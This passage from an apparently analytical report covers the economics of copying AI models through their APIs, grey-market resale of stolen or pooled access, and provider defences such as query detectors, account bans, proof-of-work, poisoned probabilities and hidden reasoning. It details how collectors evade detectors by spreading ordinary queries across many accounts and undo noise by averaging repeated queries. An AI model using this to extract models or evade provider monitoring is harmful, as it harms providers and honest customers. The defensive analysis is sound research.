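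Copying a model to build a competing one offers the largest potential gain, but only to a company that can train and sell a model. It suits companies that have money but too few chips. Lambert describes API answers as a way to obtain more computing, because the provider's chips generate them. A Chinese laboratory can get round an account ban much more easily than it can smuggle tens of thousands of processors. It also pays only for the API calls it makes, whereas its own cluster would require a large upfront commitment.

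Stolen models are hard to sell. A buyer would want to test the model first, and could resell it after paying. The buyer would also need the hardware to run it, and would risk a lawsuit and the provider recognising its own model.

The best-known leaks did not make anyone rich, because no one has a reason to buy a model that is free to download. In October 2022, intruders stole NovelAI's image generator, and free copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. In March 2023, someone posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA, which the company had given only to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face as a free download. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

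Qian, Okta, and Cohen and Fogel, whose investigations of the grey market are discussed below, all describe a trade in access to models, but none reports a sale of stolen weights. This is weak evidence that such sales do not happen, because the investigators were not looking for them and a government that bought or stole weights would keep quiet. Still, there is no public sign of a market in stolen weights comparable to the one in accounts.

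Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the saved prompts and answers. Qian could not verify how common this is. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, but their origin is unclear. If Anthropic is right about SenseTime, at least one laboratory has bought such conversations.

A heavy user might copy a model simply to stop paying for it. If the copy costs $K$ to make, the provider charges $f$ per million tokens and the copy costs $r$ per million to run, the user breaks even after

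$$\frac{K}{f-r}$$

million tokens. With the $480,000 from the first sum, a fee of $15 and an assumed running cost of $1, that is about 34 billion tokens. The user would have to need more text from the copy than the 32 billion tokens that went into training it. Very few customers do, and the sum does not even include training. A narrow task is different. Liang and colleagues' copies took fewer than 100 queries per task, so even a small business could recover the cost of the queries in days.

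### The trade in access

A reseller can profit from a model without copying it, by forwarding customers' requests to the real model and charging more than the access costs.

Qian studied China's transfer stations. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* covers smaller English-language services, including one called Poison Claude. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) investigated silver.inc, a marketplace that offers models from more than 30 providers without their permission. The cloud-security company Sysdig found a proxy of a kind that often runs on stolen keys.

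| Seller | Source of the access | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer stations | Free credits, unused quotas, split subscriptions, some stolen cards | Usually 10–30% of the official price |
| Poison Claude | Pooled accounts with free cloud credits | 5–15% of the official price |
| silver.inc | Other organisations' unprotected AI servers | 40–60% of the official price |
| The proxy Sysdig found | Probably stolen keys | $30 for 30 days |

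Free credits can supply a good deal of model access. Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credits, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Anthropic offers start-ups $25,000 to $100,000, and Google offers up to $350,000. A second service that Okta examined, Ecomagent, claimed to run on start-up credits. It had fewer than 1,000 users, and Poison Claude had 881, according to a status page its operators had left open.

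In his investigation of the resale market, which Willison (2026) summarises, Matt Lenhard also lists customer-support chatbots as a source of resold model access. If a company's chatbot has no safeguards, a reseller can send other people's requests through it, and the company pays for them.

Stolen keys are the seller's cheapest source of model access, but they cause the largest losses for others. Information Security Buzz describes a proxy that used more than 2 billion tokens, worth nearly $50,000, in four and a half days. At that rate, its victims would lose about $333,000 in a month. A seller charging $30 a month would need more than 11,000 customers to collect as much, but could profit with a few hundred because the seller does not pay for the tokens.

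Unit 42 has dealt with cases in which thieves added an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone noticed.

Buyers get cheated too. Okta's researchers found someone selling accounts for an AI video service at $40 each, falsely promising that the free trial would turn into a paid membership.

Reselling unauthorised access is the best-documented way to make money from someone else's model. It differs from model theft because the provider or a customer loses the price of the answers, and nobody has to acquire the model's abilities. The two overlap when a reseller keeps the conversations or sells to a laboratory. Willison reports that some buyers want distillation data, though most seem to want cheap tokens or access from a country the provider does not serve.

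### The expected penalty

Penalties for copying a model through an API have been small. Lambert knows of no action against any of the smaller developers who broke providers' terms by training on API outputs, so for them $p$ has been close to zero.

Resellers face few consequences. Cohen and Fogel reported that silver.inc was still operating when they published their findings. The network company Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a second address.

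A large company has more to lose, and governments have begun to threaten sanctions. When the White House announced its plans in April, Lawfare writers doubted that the plans would deter Chinese laboratories. If punishment is unlikely, even a severe penalty may not deter copying. For a company that saves $5 million by copying and faces a 2% chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed $250 million before the expected loss outweighs the saving.

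An insider who takes a model's weights risks criminal charges as an individual. A company in another country that buys the model's answers through a reseller runs a much smaller risk. This is one reason to prefer training a new model on those answers (distillation), even though stolen weights would be more valuable.

### Free models and short leads

Open models lower the value of most stolen copies, because a copy is worth only what it adds to the best model the thief could have downloaded for free. Open models can also serve as free teachers for training other models, and any developer can see their full reasoning. Someone who only wants a model to sort emails or summarise documents now has very little reason to copy a commercial one.

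The advantage of a copy is also temporary. Suppose the copy earns $2 million a month more than a product based on an open model, and open models catch up with the target in six months. If collecting the answers and training the student takes three months, the copy earns an extra $6 million. If open models catch up in four months, it earns an extra $2 million, and the larger bills in the first table would wipe out the gain.

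Epoch AI found in April that open models had trailed the leading closed ones by a fairly steady margin. A thief therefore has to keep copying, as MiniMax did when it switched to a new Claude model. Each round brings new query bills and another chance of detection. Providers can also shorten the time a copy stays useful by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Lambert thinks price competition may push some companies to offer their models only inside their own products, but expects no leading laboratory to give up its API soon, because the API is too central to what it sells.

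The remaining advantage is worth paying for. Programmers in China can download capable models free, yet many buy Claude through transfer stations despite the risk to their data. A laboratory that can offer them a model nearly as good therefore has a ready market. Such a laboratory gains most from copying if it has a strong base model and skilled staff but lacks chips and cannot buy access openly. Several of the companies Anthropic accuses fit this description. Some of them then release their models free, so other developers can benefit from the copied abilities without doing any copying.

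## Monitoring queries and accounts

A provider can make copying less profitable by catching collectors, who gather its model's answers to train a student model, before they have enough. It can look for signs of collection in a single query, in everything one account sends, or in the combined traffic of many accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic published an example of a suspicious prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it once, and a customer building a product might send dozens of versions. Tens of thousands of versions from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

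### Single queries

A detector that assesses each query separately works equally well however many accounts the collector uses. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for software that detects intrusions in energy systems, estimates how probable each query is under a model of normal traffic and flags the improbable ones. This approach suits attacks that use artificial inputs, such as Truong and colleagues', but it does not flag queries that an honest customer could have written.

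Most queries used to copy a language model could also come from ordinary users. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists common methods, including asking a model to explain its reasoning, improve a draft solution or grade an answer. It acknowledges that all of them have harmless uses. For example, students ask for worked solutions, and companies use one model to grade another.

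### One account's queries: PRADA and SEAT

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for patterns across all of a customer's queries. The distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and they expected honest queries to do the same. Many attacks at the time made new images by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces a spike of nearly equal distances. PRADA checks for this as follows:

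1. When a query arrives, the software finds the category that the target model assigns to it. It then measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer in that category. To save memory, it compares the query only with a stored selection of earlier ones.
2. It adds this distance to a list.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, it sets aside any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
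4. It tests how closely the remaining distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The fourth step uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar x$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected under a bell curve. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances fit a bell curve poorly.

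On a classifier of handwritten digits, with an alarm threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers had used up their 100 real images and begun altering them. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack based on Tramèr and colleagues' work, but that attack copied this kind of network so badly that the late detection hardly mattered.

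PRADA worked less well on traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one attack. With a threshold of 0.94, it caught that attack after 440 queries but often raised false alarms about customers who sent a series of photographs of the same sign from decreasing distances, as a self-driving car would.

Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could restore the bell curve by adding three to ten times as many useless queries. They also acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid detection.

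An attacker who sends ordinary photographs may evade PRADA without either trick. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA relies on malicious accounts mixing queries from very different sources. Orekondy and colleagues' attack takes all its photographs from one natural collection, so the distances between them are much like those between an honest customer's queries.

SEAT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces PRADA's fixed measure of distance with a learned one. It trains a network to recognise an image and an altered version of it as similar, then counts the similar pairs in each account's history. This makes the alterations harder to disguise, but a collector who sends thousands of unrelated photographs produces few similar pairs.

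Neither PRADA nor SEAT works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both on language-model queries. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. An alarm from either method is therefore almost useless for telling attackers from honest users.

### A detector for language-model traffic

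Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector, published in June 2026, examines 1,500 queries at a time, from one account or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the whole batch $X$ with a batch $Y$ of past honest queries:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The function $k$ scores how similar two queries are, and the bars mean averages over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each batch and between the batches, the result is 0. If the average between the batches falls to 0.5 and the others stay at 0.6, the result is 0.2.

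The software sets its alarm threshold without needing examples of attacks. It compares batches of queries from honest users with one another and picks the level that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published methods, which use medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text from Wikipedia. The normal queries included chatbot conversations, news articles and film reviews. In many test batches, attack queries made up only part of the traffic, as they would if an attacker used many accounts or added unrelated requests.

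The table shows the alarm rates of the new detector and of three older methods that the researchers adapted to the same task. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the average honest query.

| Share of attack queries in the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis distance | SEAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
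| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The new detector needs large batches of queries. In a smaller set of tests with 5% attack queries, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. Even with a 0.3% false-alarm rate, a service that checked 100 million queries a day in batches of 1,500 would have about 200 false alarms to investigate daily, and each would identify a batch of queries rather than a customer.

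Real traffic is also less predictable than the traffic in these tests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 24 weeks of real chatbot conversations. False alarms rose to 11.6%, while the test caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used mathematics questions and 32% of those that used programming questions. This is probably because people's interests change from week to week, whereas Liu, Guo and Dong took their honest test queries from the same collections they had used to set the threshold.

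The detector also depends on past traffic being free of attack queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of the reference queries with attack queries, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. This is a concern for any provider whose past traffic includes undetected attacks.

### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers if collectors are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to collectors, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 collectors and 9,990 honest customers, so the share of flagged accounts that belong to collectors is

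$$\frac{990}{990+9{,}990}\approx 9\%$$

Catching the last ten collectors would hardly change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to about 91%.

A second test can achieve much the same. If the provider applied another test with the same error rates to the 10,980 flagged accounts, about 980 collectors and 100 honest customers would still be flagged, making 91% of them collectors. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An honest company that sends a million similar prompts might fail tests of both volume and repetition, so a provider gains more by combining query patterns with a different kind of evidence, such as payment records.

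### Ordinary queries from many accounts

Collectors are hardest for a provider to detect when they send ordinary-looking queries from many accounts that share no payment details or network addresses. The provider then has to find groups of accounts with similar queries. *FDINet* (2023) does this by measuring how far each query departs from the target model's training data, because queries from the same attack tend to depart in similar ways. Ordinary-looking queries may depart too little for this to work.

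Khilar studied campaigns spread across many accounts, using real chatbot conversations and treating each network address as an account. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that each sent about 33 queries a week, no more than a typical user. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of them. Khilar's most reliable detector looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction at the same time.

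After settling the design, Khilar tested it once on 17 later weeks. The group detector caught campaigns built from a standard set of mathematics problems in every week, and caught 50–57% when half the queries were ordinary. When the campaign consisted entirely of real users' questions, chosen to include more mathematics than usual, the detector caught at most 4%. About 2% of weeks without a campaign produced a false alarm.

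Avoiding detection reduced the gains for a small student model that was poor at mathematics. It gained 10.4 percentage points on a test from 3,000 queries in the easily detected campaign, but only 4.4 points in the best campaign that escaped every detector. A student that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 queries and no more from 900. A collector training such a student needs so few queries that it loses almost nothing by hiding, which fits Liang and colleagues' results.

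These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The collectors made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, compared with 0.1% in the base-rate example. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The best detector's success rate also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly while the detector was still learning what was normal.

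A company that relays its own customers' requests has a steady supply of realistic queries. Moonshot's alleged relay sent only about six requests per account per day. At that rate, a relay would need about 30,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges in 90 days. Anthropic's February report described 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic counted 24,000 accounts, not many fewer than 30,000.

If relayed queries follow exactly the same pattern as those of some honest group, monitoring them can achieve little. Suppose such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. Khilar shows that no test based on queries can then catch the campaign in more than $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. If $\pi$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 1%, that limit is 10%. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might differ from ordinary users in ways a provider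 could notice, for example by mixing several people's conversations in one account.

### Karchmer's limit

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved a limit on defences that only analyse queries. When the target model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence of this kind can mathematically guarantee both that honest customers can use the model freely (completeness) and that nobody can copy it (soundness). The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard enough.

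In that problem, someone has a secret list of bits, such as (1, 0, 1). Other people see random lists and learn whether each one shares an odd or even number of 1s with the secret. For the list (1, 1, 0) the answer is "odd", because the two lists share a 1 only in the first place. If every answer were correct, they could find the secret by solving simple equations. When a small share of the answers are wrong, nobody knows a fast way to find the secret for long lists. Karchmer assumes that even algorithms with far more time than is usually considered practical would fail.

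An attacker can use the difficulty of the parity problem to disguise queries. The queries look like an honest customer's to anyone who doesn't have the attacker's secret, but the attacker can use the secret to learn the model from the answers. A defence that could distinguish these queries from an honest customer's could also solve the parity problem.

The result rules out a general guarantee but does not make monitoring useless. It applies to defences based only on queries, so a provider can still use payment records or identity checks. It also concerns a specially designed attack on decision trees, and does not show that anyone could disguise the queries needed to copy a language model. Khilar's experiments are better evidence on that question.

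### How providers link and ban accounts

Providers therefore examine other evidence alongside queries, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Khilar notes that the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, used over 3,500 accounts that all sent the same fixed prompt. In Khilar's tests, a provider that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could find 96–100% of them from their queries, but the tests assumed that the provider also knew the campaign's size.

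The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can or personal plans that carry a whole company's traffic. A collector can avoid these signs by using each account lightly, but then pays for capacity that goes unused.

Other measures make accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Its identity checks are less reliable because collectors can pay other people to pass them. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card.

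Later that month, OpenAI reported banning thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, often removing whole networks at once. It said it aims to leave collectors with less material, higher costs and slower progress. Faster bans raise a collector's cost per answer because the price of each account is spread over fewer answers. If an account costs $30 and produces 690 answers before the provider bans it, it adds about 4 cents to the cost of each answer. If the ban comes after 100 answers, it adds 30 cents, ten times the 3 cents that a 2,000-token answer costs at $15 per million tokens.

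Providers also share information, since a collector banned by one company can move to another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to use the Forum to counter Chinese copying (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). The US agencies also want cloud companies and aggregators to take part, because these companies may hold customer details that a model's developer never sees.

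### Raising the price of queries

A provider can also require every customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives each answer, as Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) propose in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. In a typical puzzle, the computer has to find a number that, when combined with the provider's message and scrambled by a fixed formula, gives a result starting with a certain number of zero bits. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check a solution in one step.

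"Calibrated" means that the puzzles get harder for queries that seem to reveal more about the model, so honest customers should mostly get easy ones. But the provider must then distinguish revealing queries from harmless ones, which is the same problem that detectors face. If the difficulty depends on an account's history, a collector can also keep the puzzles easy by spreading queries across more accounts.

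Computational puzzles suit cheap classifiers better than language models. Each puzzle would have to use 3 cents' worth of computing to double the cost of a 3-cent answer. A puzzle that cost a tenth of a cent would add only $16,000 to the cost of 16 million exchanges.

*ADAGE* (2025) increases the computing needed to copy a model by combining answers from several accounts. It protects models that analyse networks of connected items and return lists of numbers. It transforms the numbers differently for each account, so anyone combining the answers has to work out how they correspond. In the paper's tests, copying a model through two accounts took about 162 times as much computing as training one from scratch, and copying it through 20 accounts took about 1,107 times as much. A provider cannot transform text answers in this way without changing what the customer reads.

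### The cost to honest customers

Monitoring groups of accounts requires the provider to analyse all customers' queries together, including sensitive ones. Pooling queries can also leak them to other customers. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that if a detector compared new queries with a log of all customers' queries, an attacker could guess at another customer's query, submit the guess, and learn from the detector's response whether someone else had sent something similar. Shared prompt caches create a similar risk.

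Customers who test models professionally are especially likely to be mistaken for people collecting outputs to copy a model. Khilar simulated honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, and the best detector flagged them every week because it could not distinguish their coordinated change of topic from copying.

Khilar also simulated slowing a suspicious group's accounts at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. The test detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it took about three months and also flagged 82–98% of honest teams that had backup accounts.

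Mistaken bans can harm legitimate customers. In November, ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts without warning, including some who paid $200 a month (Yicai's *Sudden mass bans: ChatGPT responds*, 2026, in Chinese). It is unclear from their complaints how many of the bans were mistakes, since people who resell access also complain. Earlier, OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of a security researcher it had wrongly banned, and apologised. A customer who loses an account may also lose saved conversations and unfinished work, and if providers share their suspicions, one company's mistake could affect how others treat the customer.

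Khilar recommends that a person review each case before the provider acts. If a provider banned 20,000 accounts a week and each review took ten minutes, it would need about 83 full-time reviewers. Reviewing whole networks would take far fewer reviewers, but a mistake about one network could shut out hundreds of honest customers.

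## Altering or withholding answers

A provider that suspects an account of collecting training data can change the answers it sends instead of banning the account. Output perturbation alters a service's answers so that a student model learns less from them while honest customers lose little. Some methods alter everyone's answers, so the provider doesn't have to identify collectors, while others apply only to suspected accounts. A provider can also withhold information by returning fewer scores or hiding a language model's reasoning.

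### Rounding and bare labels

Rounding the probabilities is the simplest alteration. An attacker who sees exact probabilities can recover a logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 in three queries. If the service rounds to one decimal, the same queries give the wrong weights:

| Input | True probability | Returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the returned value | Attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
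| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.6 | 0.41 | $\beta=0.41$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 0.9 | 2.20 | $w_1=1.79$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | 0.4 | −0.41 | $w_2=-0.81$ |

The estimated weights are 10% and 19% too small, but the copy still gives the same label as the target 98.8% of the time if both inputs range evenly from −3 to 3. The labels differ only near the boundary between the categories. For the input (1.2, 3), for example, the target's probability is 47.5% and the copy's is 53.1%.

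An attacker who can send any numbers can also undo the rounding. The returned value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 where the true probability is 0.55. The attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the search range, and ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Each point gives an accurate equation, and three points are enough if they do not all come from the same jump.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can still find the boundary and match all the target's labels. The attacker cannot tell how confident the target is, because other weights, such as (4, −2) with a bias of 1, produce the same boundary.

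Orekondy and colleagues found in tests that returning only labels, without probabilities, protects classifiers with many categories more than those with few. But honest customers also lose information. A doctor who sees only the label "disease" cannot tell whether its probability is 51% or 99%.

### Poisoned probabilities

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning in 2020. The service still returns probabilities, but alters them to push a student model's training in the wrong direction.

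Let $y$ be the target's true list of probabilities and $\tilde y$ the list it returns. Training on $\tilde y$ moves the student's weights in the direction $G^\top\tilde y$, where $G$ describes how each weight affects the logarithm of each of the student's probabilities. The service looks for the list that turns this direction furthest from the true one:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|}\right\|^2$$

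$$\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\tilde y_i=1,\quad d(y,\tilde y)\le\varepsilon$$

The first two constraints make $\tilde y$ a valid list of probabilities. The third limits its distance $d$ from the truth, and so limits the harm to honest customers.

Suppose the target model gives "cat" 60%, "lynx" 30% and "lorry" 10%, and an untrained student model gives each a third. Training on the unaltered answer would raise the student's logit for "cat", lower "lynx" slightly and lower "lorry" a lot. If the service returns 50%, 5% and 45% instead, "cat" still ranks first, but the student learns that cats look more like lorries than like lynxes. The change to its three logits points about 78 degrees away from the direction the unaltered answer would have produced.

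The provider cannot see the student's weights, so it calculates $G$ on a network of its own and assumes the result also applies to the student. It can also require the top label to stay the same, so that customers who read only the label are unaffected. But an attacker can then discard the probabilities and train on the unaltered labels.

Attackers can also try to reverse the alterations. An attacker who can guess the provider's method can apply it to other models' answers, then train a network to recover the true probabilities from the altered ones. *ModelGuard* (2024) aims to counter this by making the returned list of probabilities carry as little information as possible about the true one, within a limit on distortion. A service might return 60%, 28% and 12% whether the true list was 62%, 30% and 8% or 58%, 25% and 17%. No recovery program could determine from that answer which list was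 true. The attacker could still train on the labels.

### Training a model to be hard to copy

Many defences alter answers mainly for unusual inputs, on the assumption that attackers lack data like the target's own. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that this is increasingly unrealistic because large models train on public data that attackers can also get. Their method therefore treats all queries alike. It replaces the target $f$ with a defended model $d$, trained against a simulated student $s$:

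$$\min_d\max_s\left[\,\mathbb E\,L(f(x),d(x))-\lambda\,\mathbb E\,L(s(\tilde x),d(\tilde x))\right]$$

$L$ measures how much two models' answers differ. The first term keeps the defended model's answers close to the original's on normal inputs $x$. The second rewards the defended model when even a well-trained student fails to match its answers on altered inputs $\tilde x$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

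The training software crops, flips, distorts and recolours the training pictures, then trains the student model on the defended model's answers to them. It adjusts the defended model to increase the student's error, then repeats the training and adjustment. The provider trains several defended models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities, so it must run all of them for every query.

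*MISLEADER* has two weaknesses. A real attacker may use better data or a better training method than the simulated student. Honest customers also send badly lit or oddly cropped photographs, which resemble the inputs on which the model is trained to be hard to match. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), describing a method that Dong helped develop, as he did *MISLEADER*, lists the earlier method among defences that "typically degrade utility for legitimate users".

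### Noise for suspected accounts

*Caliber* leaves most customers' answers unchanged and adds random noise to the logits for accounts that a detector has flagged. The provider chooses how much of the model's accuracy to preserve for flagged accounts, and the software calculates how much noise to add.

The right amount of noise depends on the gap between the top two logits. With noise of standard deviation 2.5 on each logit, a label that leads its only rival by 3.5 stays ahead 84% of the time, compared with 61% for a lead of 1. *Caliber* measures the median gap for each model and scales the noise to it. Across more than 30 combinations of models and tests, accuracy was typically within about 1% of the provider's target.

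The researchers then trained students on the noisy answers. One test used photographs in 100 categories, and the other used multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows percentages correct when the provider aimed to keep 95%, 85% or 75% of the model's normal accuracy:

| Model | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: target, as the flagged account sees it | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
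| Photographs: student with the same architecture | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| Exam questions: target, as the flagged account sees it | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Exam questions: largest student (64.2 before the attack) | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the strongest noise setting, the largest student model gained nothing on the exam questions from 12,042 queries. But on photographs, the noise lowered the flagged account's score by 16.8 points and the student's by only 10.8. An honest customer flagged by mistake can therefore lose more than a thief, because a customer uses each answer separately, while a student learns from thousands of answers whose errors partly cancel.

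When the defence added new noise to every answer, averaging the answers to 16 repeats of each query raised the student's accuracy on the photographs to 60.4%, almost the same as with no defence. Sending 25,000 photographs 16 times each would cost only $400–800 at the $1–2 per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues quoted.

The provider can prevent this by deriving the noise from the input, much as the logit defence against last-layer theft does. In that test, 16 repeats left the student at 50.3%. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could still average answers to slightly different versions of each input.

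*Caliber* works best on services that return scores. If a service returns only labels, noise has no effect unless it changes some of them. In the researchers' test, changing labels reduced the student model's accuracy from 60.5% to 44.9%, but taking the most common label from 64 repeats of each query raised it to 56.0%.

### Text that makes a poor teacher

Most language-model services return text without scores, so a defence has to change the words. One approach changes how the model chooses each token. Antidistillation sampling (2025) uses a small model as a stand-in for the thief's student and works roughly as follows:

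1. The provider makes a second version of the stand-in with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at its task.
2. For each possible next token $x$, the software compares the probabilities the two versions give it. The difference in their logarithms, divided by the size of the shift, is $\Delta(x)$. A positive value means that training on the token would probably harm the student.
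3. The target then favours harmful tokens that it already considers plausible:

$$P(x)\propto P_{\text{target}}(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

Suppose the target gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The probabilities then become about 36% and 64%. A larger $\lambda$ harms the student more, but it also makes the target more likely to produce errors.

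In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter described a setting at which the target model still solved 80% of its problems. Student models trained on its traces scored about 45%, compared with 62% for those trained on ordinary traces. Most of the text looked reasonable, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer-protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expected that an attacker could get around the defence with filters.

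DOGe, also from 2025, retrains the target's last layer so that its normal output misleads students. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) criticises the leading methods of this kind for making the target itself much less accurate. It instead lets the target reason normally and then rewrites the trace. The rewriting also adds a watermark.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a gentler rewriting method called PART. A small model removes self-talk, such as "wait, let me check that", from the target's reasoning and reorders the intermediate conclusions. A person can still follow the argument, but a student model trained to predict each word in order learns less from it. The researchers report that PART consistently disrupted distillation.

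Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test the student immediately after distillation, while a real laboratory would continue training it with reinforcement learning. Some defences that seemed to work after distillation failed after this further training, probably because reinforcement learning needs only a few successes to build on.

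Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace. This is a serious problem for PART, which is designed to preserve the information in the trace. They suggest that analysing many queries together may be a better defence.

### A trap made of useless facts

Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, leaves the target's own answers intact but is meant to waste the collector's queries. It is designed for use against programs that pick their next question from names and terms in the previous answer. The provider prepares 1,500 true but useless facts for each field, such as details of the ancient theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease. Each fact mentions three others, so a program that follows one is led to more.

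In one defence, the service prepares facts about a set of topics in advance. When a session looks suspicious, it adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. If the collector asks about the topic, the service returns the prepared fact. In tests with GPT-4.1 as the target, this trap reduced the agreement between GPT-4.1 and student models trained on the collected answers by an average of 6.2% across medicine, finance and law. The accuracy of answers to honest customers did not fall.

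That reduction is small, and the rule for spotting collectors is crude. Each query starts with a suspicion score of 0.20. The score rises by 0.15 if the query is at least eight tokens long, by up to 0.15 for words such as "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the session continues. The trap starts when the score passes 0.6. If the provider assumes a collector will send 1,000 queries, a session of long queries triggers the trap after about 357, even without suspicious words, and a busy honest customer would also send that many.

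The harm to such a customer is fairly mild because the added sentences are true, though they could be a nuisance in a medical product. A collector can delay the trap by splitting the work into separate sessions, and a collector who has prepared all the questions in advance can ignore the added topics.

### Hiding the reasoning

Commercial developers rely more on hiding the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment on how much this helps. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI discloses measures against extraction of AI "reasoning"* (2026, in Japanese) gives the details.

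One of OpenAI's most capable models, described as "Astra-class", worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that customers see and the other on the exact traces. It tested the students' hacking skills before and after giving both a small amount of reinforcement learning, with different limits on the length of their reasoning. The largest limit was about 520,000 tokens, weighted by type, and the smallest reported here was about 16,000.

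| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

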